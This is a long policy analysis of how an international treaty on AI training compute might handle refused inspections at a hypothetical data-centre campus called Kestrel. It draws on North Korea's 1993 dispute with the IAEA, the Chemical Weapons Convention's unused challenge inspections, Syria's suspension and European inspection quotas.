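Interim measures are restrictions that apply until a dispute is over. The Indus arbitrators imposed one when they limited the height of India's dam wall. At Kestrel, the treaty could require the operator to preserve its records, cut the links between its chips, stay under a power cap or switch the chips off.

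Preserving records is the cheapest of these measures, because the operator would pay only for storage. It would keep its logs, code and saved weights, and send the treaty organisation digital fingerprints of the files within hours. This would protect evidence but would not stop any training.

Cutting links does slow training down. The operator would disconnect the fast cables between groups of 128 chips, and inspectors would seal the empty ports. Each group would then need 228 days to pass 10^24 FLOP. A group could still answer customers' queries, because 128 H100 chips have about 10 terabytes of memory, five times what the weights of a trillion-weight model take up. But permitted training would slow down too. A run of 10^23 FLOP that Hall 4 could normally finish in six hours would take a single group 23 days.

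A power cap is easy to monitor from outside, but it does not suit a low threshold. To keep the campus below 10^24 FLOP for 30 days, the cap would have to limit it to about 1.3 of its 80 megawatts, enough to run about 960 chips, which amounts to a shutdown. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the campus could run at full power for 48 days before reaching the threshold, and a cap of about 43 megawatts would keep it below the threshold for a three-month dispute. The cap would need a safety margin, because chips do more operations per unit of energy when they run more slowly.

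The strictest measure is Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft, which requires unverifiable hardware to be switched off. The draft also allows for devices on the chips that let the council disable the chips remotely. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down all four halls would cost about $2.9 million a day, or $2.1 billion over a two-year case. A treaty with a switch-off rule needs fast procedures, and probably compensation for an operator that turns out to have complied.

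Someone also has to order these measures before the operator can evade them. Article III of the MIRI draft is a useful model, although it covers changes to thresholds and other limits. It lets the Director-General make such a change immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A treaty could grant the same 30-day power over interim measures, as long as the accused state could not veto their use.

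### A hall that does live military work

Kestrel's government would object most strongly to a shutdown of Hall 4. If the armed forces use the hall to search satellite images for signs of an attack, switching it off could make them less able to detect one. A rival planning an attack could request an inspection to bring this about, and compensation afterwards would not repair the damage. The MIRI draft allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, but Article VII(3) makes no exception for military hardware that nobody can verify.

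One answer is to restrict only Halls 1 to 3, whose commercial use nobody disputes. This would remove four fifths of the computing and leave the defence work unaffected. It would be mostly sufficient under a threshold of 10^26, which Hall 4 alone would need eight months to reach, but not under the Kestrel threshold, which Hall 4 could reach in two and a half days.

Under a milder restriction for Hall 4, the government could choose 960 chips to keep fully connected and divide the rest into sealed groups of 128. All 12,000 chips could keep running finished models, and the 960 connected chips would need a month to pass the threshold. Inspectors would see cables and seals but no secret data. This assumes that a forbidden run would start from scratch. If the operator had already done nine tenths of it, the 960 chips could finish in three days, so the technical panel would still have to check where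 any starting weights came from.

In a real emergency, the government would reconnect the chips whatever the treaty required. The treaty could allow this if the government gave immediate notice and restored the seals within a few days. The rival should then have the right to reconnect its own restricted halls for the same length of time.

### North Korea in 1993

North Korea's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest precedent for a government that calls a suspected site military and then refuses inspection. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. In May of that year it declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

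Samples from its laboratory at Yongbyon contradicted this. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two shows when somebody separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same work, which suggested that North Korea had made more than it admitted. (Nothing in a file of model weights ages in this way, so inspectors at Kestrel could not date a training run from the weights alone.)

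To estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made, the agency needed to examine more of the waste. American satellite photographs showed two sites near Yongbyon that seemed to hold some. Workers had hidden one under soil and trees and buried the lower floor of a building at the other. North Korea said both sites were military.

On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded a special inspection of both sites. The agency had carried out only one special inspection before, in Romania, at the government's request. North Korea refused and objected to the agency's use of American intelligence. On 25 February, after its closed session on the photographs, the agency's board gave North Korea a month to comply.

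On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It blamed military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and accused the agency of bias. The board found on 1 April that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

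The inspectors still could not enter the two sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the agency set aside the ones it needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon and began to seek sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea stopped producing plutonium, and the United States promised fuel oil and two new reactors. North Korea did not have to open its past work to full inspection until the first new reactor was well advanced, and construction never reached that stage.

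The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. As far as the public record shows, the agency has never taken samples at either waste site.

The freeze was worthwhile because it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. But North Korea's refusal also succeeded, since it kept both sites closed and obtained concessions. The agency lost some of its best remaining evidence, the fuel rods, 15 months after it had demanded access to the waste sites. North Korea might have ignored a rule requiring it to preserve the rods during the dispute, but the breach would have been clear whatever the closed sites contained.

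Kestrel's government could also respond to a demand for access by giving notice that it will leave the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, during which the campus could carry out almost 2 × 10^26 operations. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, and the departing state must use that time to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for this requirement. A more modest rule would keep any pending inspection and interim measures in force until the withdrawal took effect.

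### What a refusal proves

Refusing an inspection can be a breach in its own right. Paragraph 10 of *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires every party to permit a challenge inspection. Under a similar rule, the Kestrel council could respond to a refusal without first deciding whether a forbidden run had taken place.

Whether the refusal is also evidence of a run depends, as it does before arbitrators, on how often an honest government would refuse the same thing. The odds of a violation change as follows:

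odds after = odds before × (share of violators who would refuse ÷ share of compliant governments who would refuse).

A government's refusal to give full access to a military hall is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose that after such a refusal the council puts the chance of a violation at 25 per cent, and the panel then offers a test that reveals only a yes or no. If 90 per cent of violators that refuse full access would also refuse this test, but only 10 per cent of compliant governments that refuse full access would, a second refusal raises the chance of a violation to 75 per cent.

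These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the last. If half of the compliant governments would refuse even the yes-or-no test, because they distrust the equipment or object on principle, the suspicion rises only to 38 per cent. Governments that treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof were wrong, and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal in the Corfu Channel case.

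A treaty can avoid much of this guesswork by making "unverified" a separate finding. If the government refused every reasonable test, the council would record each offer and refusal, declare Hall 4 unverified and keep the interim measures in place until the government accepted a test. This would also put pressure on an honest government, but an honest government could end the pressure by allowing a test.

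### Remedies under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under paragraphs 22 to 25 of Article IX, both disputing states may take part when the convention's Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report. If the council concludes that further action may be necessary, it must take appropriate measures to restore compliance, which can include recommendations to the conference of all members.

It is less clear whether the council can formally declare a state in breach. Paragraph 22 only requires it to "address any concerns" about non-compliance. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), the US State Department argued that this wording does not let the council decide whether a state is in breach, and called the paragraph a compromise with developing countries that wanted an international body to decide. An AI treaty should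 state whether its council has this power, or the accused state will dispute the council's authority as well as the facts.

The conference's powers are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance*:

- If a state misses a deadline that the council has set for correcting a problem, the conference can restrict or suspend its rights under the convention until it complies.
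- If a banned activity may seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures to the members.
- In especially grave cases, it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

UNIDIR (2023), a United Nations research institute, points out that the convention does not rank breaches by severity. Members would therefore have to make a political decision about how serious closing Hall 4 was.

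Syria was the first state to lose its rights in this way. In July 2020, the council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and correct its earlier declarations. The Director-General confirmed in October that Syria had made no progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The conference suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021 (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021), more than nine months after the council's request. Kestrel could carry out about 6 × 10^26 operations in that time.

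The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. That met the two-thirds requirement because abstentions did not count. If they had, the 87 votes in favour would have been 64 per cent of the 136 cast, and the motion would have failed.

In November 2023, OPCW (2023) announced that the conference had also decided on measures to restrict chemical transfers to Syria. But Syria opened its hidden sites only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The conference then adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), and the council restored the country's voting rights in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has reason to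 believe there were another 100. The suspension had not persuaded Assad's government to cooperate, though it gave the new government a reason to do so.

The members were more lenient with the convention's largest possessors of chemical weapons. The United States and Russia were both going to miss the deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their stocks. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its weapons and Russia 60 per cent. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the council did not consider Article XII a viable option. The conference let the two countries continue under their own destruction plans, and the American plan ran until September 2023. Iran objected that the decision did not recognise the two countries' non-compliance or report it to the United Nations.

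This leniency was reasonable because both countries were destroying their weapons openly. A government that closes Hall 4 has a weaker claim to leniency. Still, members that depend on a state for chips or military protection would hesitate to suspend its rights, and losing a vote in The Hague would hardly outweigh the value of a secret model.

### Remedies in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has penalties that would matter more to a state with many chips. Under Article XI, if the treaty's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or new restrictions on AI work, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include force.

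When a state refuses access but no violation has been proven, more monitoring is a suitable remedy because it would supply the missing evidence in future. Making the state give up hardware directly limits what it can train next. If Kestrel lost the 48,000 chips in Halls 1 to 3, the campus would need eight months instead of 48 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Neither remedy would remove a model that the operator had already trained and copied. Sanctions could hurt the whole economy, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

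All of these decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself. But Article XII lets a single state take protective actions on "credible evidence", and the council reviews them afterwards. In a dispute between the two founding members, the accused state could therefore block the milder remedies but not protective action, which is the most dangerous.

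### The case for and against force

The draft's protective actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, a state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The state may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to retaliate.

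Scher and colleagues argue that nobody could undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence, so a state must be able to prevent it. They think governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. In their view, stating the rules openly strengthens deterrence and makes misuse less likely. They also expect that governments could shut down most data centres without much harm to people nearby. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

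The legal basis for a strike is weak. The United Nations Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51, which the draft invokes, recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but a training run is not an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over other treaties that conflict with it, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to a strike on its own territory.

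A strike might also fail, because it could destroy Hall 4 but leave copies of the weights elsewhere. It would probably end inspections too. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. If Hall 4 belonged to a nuclear-armed state, its government might well treat the strike as the start of a war, even if it had promised not to retaliate.

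Much of the disagreement comes down to how dangerous the suspected run is. If a major war would be as bad as the catastrophe that the strike is meant to prevent, the strike reduces the total danger only if

v × c × s > w,

where v is the chance that the run is under way, c is the chance that the finished model would cause a catastrophe, s is the chance that the strike would prevent this, and w is the chance that it would start a war. Suppose that v is 75 per cent and s is 50 per cent. If c is 10 per cent, the strike makes sense only if the risk of war is below about 4 per cent. If c is one in 10,000, the risk of war must be below about one in 27,000.

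A run just above 10^24 FLOP probably belongs near the lower figure. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed that level by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. They would reply that better algorithms will make later models of the same size more dangerous, and that human extinction would be far worse than a war. But their draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits aims at superintelligence, so even an army's logistics model could meet one of the conditions for a strike. The strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

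The case against force is stronger for a refusal at Kestrel, because the evidence would consist of ambiguous power readings and the refusal itself, and the possible target would be a military facility. A treaty could omit any permission to use force without removing whatever right of self-defence states already have under the Charter.

Scher and colleagues also mention less violent ways to stop the chips. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. If a government refused inspection, the others could let the licences lapse. The estimate Scher and colleagues consider most relevant is that secure controls on chips need two to five more years of development. Even then, few armed forces would put chips in Hall 4 that a rival could switch off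 during a war, so the method suits Halls 1 to 3 better.

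## Why states have not requested challenge inspections

The procedures for getting inspectors into Kestrel begin only when a state asks for an inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, and nobody has reported a request since. Members have also never requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's procedure for a state that says it has come under chemical attack.

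Members have accused each other of violations many times in those years. Five cases show what governments did instead of asking for an inspection.

### Five accusations

In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the United States never requested an inspection. Tucker suggested that it did not want to disclose the intelligence behind the claim. The United States may also have estimated the size of the stockpile without knowing where it was, and a request has to name a site. In 2018 it accused Iran of violations again but still made no request.

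In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. Britain blamed Russia and said it had intelligence that Russia had made small stocks of Novichok within the previous decade. It could have requested a challenge inspection of Shikhany, a Russian town with a long-established chemical weapons laboratory. Instead it invited OPCW experts to Salisbury to identify the poison, and expelled 23 Russian diplomats. Its allies expelled more than a hundred others. In June 2018, at a special conference that Britain had sought, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The poisoning also led members to add Novichok agents to the convention's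 list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, according to Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

A month after the Salisbury attack, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine bomb on the town of Douma and killed about 43 people. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017, because the Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year. On the second visit they found no listed chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the convention.

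Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah before bombing it. The earlier visits had been weak. Syria postponed the first, which gave it more than five weeks' warning, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have added an American observer, monitoring of the exits and much shorter notice. His case is good if the aim was to find out what was happening at Barzah. But the three governments had already made up their minds, and they wanted to punish the attack on Douma within days. In November 2018, after the bombing, OPCW inspectors found traces of a listed chemical at Barzah, which President Assad's government never adequately explained.

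Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals in Russia's war against Ukraine, but neither has requested a challenge inspection of the other. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made three technical visits, which confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In November 2026 Ukraine circulated a report claiming more than 14,000 cases of Russian use since 2022. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia denies the charge. It asked the OPCW for assistance in July 2025, but three months later Russia and the OPCW were still exchanging notes about what Russia wanted.

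In May 2025 the United States said it had concluded that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024, and it later imposed sanctions. Sudan denies this. Three African states sent Sudan questions through the council. In November 2026 Britain again asked Sudan to complete its own investigation and share the findings with the OPCW, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

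### Exposed sources, clean results and retaliation

Fear of exposing intelligence sources fits the Iranian case best. It seems a weaker explanation for Syria, where Greengarden points to thousands of videos of the attacks and their victims. But the videos show where chemical weapons landed, and a state requesting an inspection has to say where the accused state makes or stores them, which it usually learns from spies or satellites. Governments do disclose such intelligence when they want to. The United States and its allies revealed to Syria that they suspected the Barzah site when they bombed it, and Britain published some of its intelligence on Novichok within weeks of the Salisbury attack.

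A more serious worry is that inspectors might find no violation. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if OPCW inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia would use this to discredit the organisation. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada similarly argues that an inspection could clear a suspected state while other states still doubted its innocence.

Logically, a clean result should count for little if the inspection was likely to miss the evidence. Suppose that a state is 80 per cent sure of another's guilt, and that an inspection has a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if the other state is guilty. After an empty search, the chance of guilt is

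0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67 per cent.

An inspection that finds nothing should lower the suspicion only from 80 to 67 per cent, but the accused government can announce that inspectors came and found nothing. Greengarden replies that the accuser can ask again, because the convention sets no limit on requests. But the chance of success falls from 40 per cent for the first inspection to 33 per cent for the second, and the accuser would be asking after an embarrassing failure.

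This explanation fits the recent cases well. A laboratory can make enough Novichok for an assassination in a small room and then clean the room. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, and police forces may legally keep CS gas, so a depot full of either would not prove a violation by itself. An inspector who found a rack of chips in Hall 4 would have the same difficulty. The explanation fits Iran less well, because several thousand tonnes of chemical agent are hard to hide from inspectors who know where to look.

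The accused state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request together so that no single one becomes the target, and he expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The joint request is sensible, but his confidence in the council seems misplaced, because a vindictive request is as hard to block as a justified one. For example, 31 governments would have to vote to block a Russian request to inspect Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

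The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the US president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal would put the United States in breach. The law reduces the damage that a retaliatory inspection could do, but it also weakens American requests to inspect other countries, since Iran or Russia could turn inspectors away and cite the American statute.

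Fear of a retaliatory inspection does little to explain the Sudanese case. Mauritania, Chad and Benin, which questioned Sudan, have few secret chemical sites to inspect, yet they did not request an inspection either.

### Patrons, milder tools, lost practice and money

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator's patron is a great power. They give no figures, and the five cases support the claim only in part. Russia repeatedly used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria, but it has no veto in the OPCW's council. Greengarden lists 12 council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and backed the air strikes. The United States, Britain and France could not have voted on a joint request of their own, but the other nine on the list would have been enough, because with 38 members voting, only eight need to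 withhold their votes to stop the council from blocking an inspection.

Russia now has even less influence on the council. It lost its seat in 2023, when it fell one vote short, and has failed to regain it. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine has a seat until 2028, as the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET reports in *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Fear of losing a council vote therefore cannot explain why nobody has requested an inspection of Russia. A patron's protection matters more after an inspection. If Russia can stop the Security Council from punishing a violator, other states have less to gain from proving the violation.

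The use of milder tools explains more of why states have not requested challenge inspections. Bertha describes how the United Nations and the OPCW set up special missions for Syria instead of using the convention's own procedures. The Fact-Finding Mission of 2014, for example, determined whether someone had used chemical weapons but did not identify who. The OPCW has also carried out special operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. A government that invites experts to its territory does not have to accuse anyone formally, expose its spies or risk a retaliatory inspection.

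These missions were useful because the evidence of an attack was often outside the attacker's control. British hospitals had the Skripals' blood, and Ukrainian soldiers held the trench with the tear gas in it. The rival at Kestrel has nothing comparable, because almost all the evidence stays on the campus. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could learn a good deal about violations without challenge inspections, but members of an AI treaty probably could not.

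The procedure may also have become harder to use over time. Tucker warned in 2002 that the longer states left it unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof a requesting state would need. Bertha adds that the first request would attract enormous attention and raise expectations that the inspectors might not be able to meet. This cannot explain why no state requested an inspection of Iran in 2000, when the convention was three years old, but it may help explain why no state has requested one since.

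The inspectors have kept in practice. In May 2025, 13 of them rehearsed complex inspections in Slovakia with real chemical agents. Member states have done less to prepare. By the end of that month, 51 of the 193 had not named the airports or other points where a team could enter, 49 had not provided, promised or waived the required two-year visas, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies for inspectors. An accused state could use any of these gaps to delay a team that is supposed to arrive at 12 hours' notice.

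Lack of money is a recent problem. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros and had used up a reserve of 8 million, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The biological and chemical weapons expert Greg Koblentz said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the 17 million euros it owed for the year. That would leave about 13.6 million unpaid, roughly two thirds of the total shortfall of 20 million reported in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all departments to pause operations from the start of December. She warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless members paid their arrears very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения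 операций в организации с 1 января*.

Koblentz expects the shortage to prevent new investigations in Ukraine and Sudan. The shortage could deter a request in 2027, but it does not explain why states made none in the previous 29 years. An AI treaty could face a similar shortage if the United States and China pay most of the dues, because either could disable the inspectorate by withholding its share. The sums are small for the AI industry. At $2 per chip-hour, the Kestrel campus would earn the equivalent of the OPCW's annual budget in about a month.

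Across the five cases, states seem to have avoided requesting challenge inspections mainly because they had milder tools and feared that an inspection would find nothing. In the Iran case, the risk of exposing intelligence sources also mattered. Syria's patrons were a factor too, mainly because they limited what proof of a violation could achieve.

### An invented calculation

These costs can add up to silence even when a state is fairly sure that another is cheating. The following example is invented, and its units measure only how much the requesting state cares about each outcome. Proof of a violation is worth 100 to it, and an empty search costs it 40. Whatever the inspectors find, exposing its sources costs 15 and retaliation costs 10. If p is the chance that the inspectors find proof, a request pays only if

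100p − 40(1 − p) − 15 − 10 > 0,

which means that p must be above 65/140, or 46 per cent.

A state that is 80 per cent sure of a violation, and gives the inspectors a 50 per cent chance of detecting one, has a 40 per cent chance of obtaining proof. On average, requesting an inspection would leave it 9 units worse off, so it does not request one. At the same level of suspicion, the inspectors would need a 58 per cent chance of detecting a violation for a request to be worthwhile.

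| Change to the example | Chance of proof needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 46% |
| A milder tool worth 10 units is available instead | 54% |
| Retaliation costs nothing | 39% |
| Exposing sources costs nothing | 36% |
| An empty search costs 5 | 29% |
| An empty search costs 5 and retaliation costs nothing | 19% |

Reducing the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing has the largest effect of any single change. If the state in the example lost 5 units from such a search and none from retaliation, it would gain 22 units on average by requesting an inspection.

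The calculation also shows why members may request too few inspections for their own good. The requesting state bears most of the burden, while every member benefits from learning about a violation, so each government would prefer that another one made the request. If proof were worth another 200 to the other members together, a request would benefit the membership as a whole whenever the chance of proof was above 19 per cent.

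Reducing the political harm from requesting an inspection would not be enough at Kestrel if the operator had deleted its records. If the deletion cut the chance of detection from 50 to 20 per cent, a rival that was 80 per cent sure of a forbidden run would have only a 16 per cent chance of getting proof, which is below every figure in the table.

### Whether the threat deters

The absence of requests does not by itself show whether challenge inspections work. Defenders of the convention can argue that it is a sign of success, because a government planning a secret weapons factory may drop the plan if inspectors could arrive at short notice. But there would also be no requests if governments had stopped taking the procedure seriously.

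Better evidence comes from what new governments find when they take over. Libya joined the convention in 2004, and after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared hundreds of mustard gas shells that he had hidden. In Syria, inspectors and the new authorities have discovered large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Assad fell. The OPCW has kept a continuous presence there since October 2025, according to OPCW (2026), and it verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026. Both dictators hid weapons while any other member could have demanded an inspection. The threat of inspection did not make them give up those weapons, but both programmes had begun before their countries joined, and the two cases are weak evidence about governments that never started one.

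If the threat of a challenge inspection deters states from building large chemical weapons factories, violators should prefer violations that inspectors could hardly prove, such as those involving chlorine, tear gas or a few grams of nerve agent. Most of the recent cases involve these weapons, which fits the deterrence view. But the same pattern could arise because routine inspections make large factories risky, or because armies no longer want thousands of tonnes of nerve agent.

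The most direct evidence of whether the threat of inspection deters states would be internal records, such as minutes in which officials rejected a secret site because inspectors might come, or dismissed that possibility. Governments could also test the threat by privately telling a suspected state that they were about to request an inspection. If suspected states regularly responded by opening their sites or correcting their declarations, the threat would have some force.

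Deterrence also depends on how likely a violator thinks a request is. Suppose that its loss from getting caught would be five times its gain from the violation, and that an inspection would catch it half the time. The threat of inspection would then deter it only if it thought the chance of a request was above 40 per cent. Few governments would believe the chance was that high after almost three decades without a request. At Kestrel, the operator would also have to believe that inspectors could still find evidence when they arrived.

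### Inspections that states do use

European governments inspected each other's armed forces thousands of times under agreements that gave each state a yearly quota. The Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last fully revised in 2011, requires states to exchange information about their forces and accept visits to check it. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Its quotas depended on how many "objects of verification" a state had, mostly military units and storage sites.

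| Type of inspection | Number a state must accept each year |
|---|---|
| Vienna Document, inspection of an area | 3, with no more than 1 from the same state |
| Vienna Document, evaluation visit to a unit | 1 for every 60 units or part of 60, up to 15 |
| Conventional forces treaty, declared sites | 15% of its objects of verification, after the first years of reductions |
| Conventional forces treaty, challenge inspections | Up to 23% of the number for declared sites |

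Under the conventional forces treaty, a state with 200 objects of verification had to accept 30 inspections of declared sites and up to about seven challenge inspections a year. If it reported 200 units under the Vienna Document, it would also have to accept three area inspections and four evaluation visits. Members of the conventional forces treaty carried out more than 4,000 inspections in roughly its first 15 years. The United States and Russia carried out 328 under New START's quotas.

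States used these quota inspections because requesting one accused nobody. Each government expected to inspect and be inspected every year, and an unused inspection lapsed in December. Armed forces set up permanent teams for the work. Inspections normally found nothing unusual, so that result embarrassed neither side. Retaliation meant little because the other side's inspectors were coming anyway. In the hypothetical calculation, a quota removes most of the harm from an empty search as well as the harm from retaliation.

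The European quotas also had gaps that matter for Hall 4. Under the Vienna Document, a state can keep inspectors out of sensitive points within the area they are visiting. Under the conventional forces treaty, a state could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave all reasonable assurance that the area contained none of the weapons the treaty limited. The quotas also stopped working when relations broke down. Russia stopped accepting inspections under the conventional forces treaty in December 2007. In January 2022, while massing troops near Ukraine, it refused inspections under the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic.

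### Quotas for data centres

The MIRI draft's figure of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country is a ceiling rather than a quota, and each inspection still needs the council's consensus. To get the benefit of the European quotas, negotiators would have to give the parties a right to a set number of inspections a year without a vote, and expect most of them to be used.

Twenty inspections a year would reach only a small share of the sites in a large country. If the country had 200 large data centres and inspectors chose 20 at random each year, a given site would have a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a visit. Even if inspectors made all 20 visits to Kestrel and stayed 84 hours each time, they would be on site for only 19 per cent of the year, and the campus can pass the training threshold in 12 hours. Inspectors on quota visits would therefore need to check sealed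 meters and records covering the whole period since the last visit.

The right would also have to cover halls with a security designation. Otherwise inspectors would get regular access to Halls 1 to 3, but the rival would still have to make a formal accusation to reach Hall 4. A treaty could reserve a few of the 20 inspections for late in the year, because a state that had received its full quota by June would know that nobody could inspect it again until January.

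### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators share voluntarily. At Kestrel, nine days of high, steady load might have set off an alarm without the rival having to reveal its hidden sensor.

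The proposal leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be, which is the hardest part of the design. Suppose that the system checks 500 data centres every week, two forbidden runs take place each year, and the system detects 80 per cent of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its weekly checks, it will produce 260 false alarms a year and an average of 1.6 true ones, so about one alarm in 160 would be real. To keep false alarms down to 20 a year, the system could raise no more than one in 1,300 checks. That would be difficult, because processing a large batch of documents can look much like training.

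A treaty could reduce the number of inspections by requiring operators to respond to an alarm within a day or two by handing over power readings and job records for each hall, before any visit. If these records explained 95 per cent of the false alarms, about 13 false alarms and 1.6 true ones would remain, which fits within 20 inspections a year even if all the sites were in one country. About 11 per cent of those inspections would concern a real violation. With a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would find proof in about 5.5 per cent of all inspections.

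No government would accept those odds if it had to make the accusation itself. But in the invented calculation, the required chance of proof would fall to just under 5 per cent if an alarm exposed no sources and provoked no retaliation, and an empty search counted as a loss of 5. The margin is narrow, and operators and governments would quickly lose patience with a system that raised more false alarms.

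Operators would also try to learn what activates the triggers. If the treaty published the rule, a developer could keep its power use just below the limit or run meaningless computations to disguise training. If the rule stayed secret, an accused government could say that the treaty's staff had designed it to target that country. Readings from sealed meters inside the data centres would be harder to manipulate than grid data, but the triggers would then work only at sites that had already accepted monitoring.

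### Requests by the secretariat

The treaty could also give its technical staff the power to request an inspection. The OPCW's staff lack this power, so they could not act on their own initiative over Sudan. An independent official would have no military sites to protect, and a request from such an official would look less like one rival harassing another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's experience shows that officials may hold back too. Its director general can demand a special inspection, but after North Korea refused one in 1993, the agency did not demand another. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the United States later called a secret nuclear reactor. Syria let the agency's inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return. The United States urged the agency to consider a special inspection, but the agency never demanded one. In 2011 the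 agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. An official who depends on governments for money and reappointment shares some of their reasons for caution.

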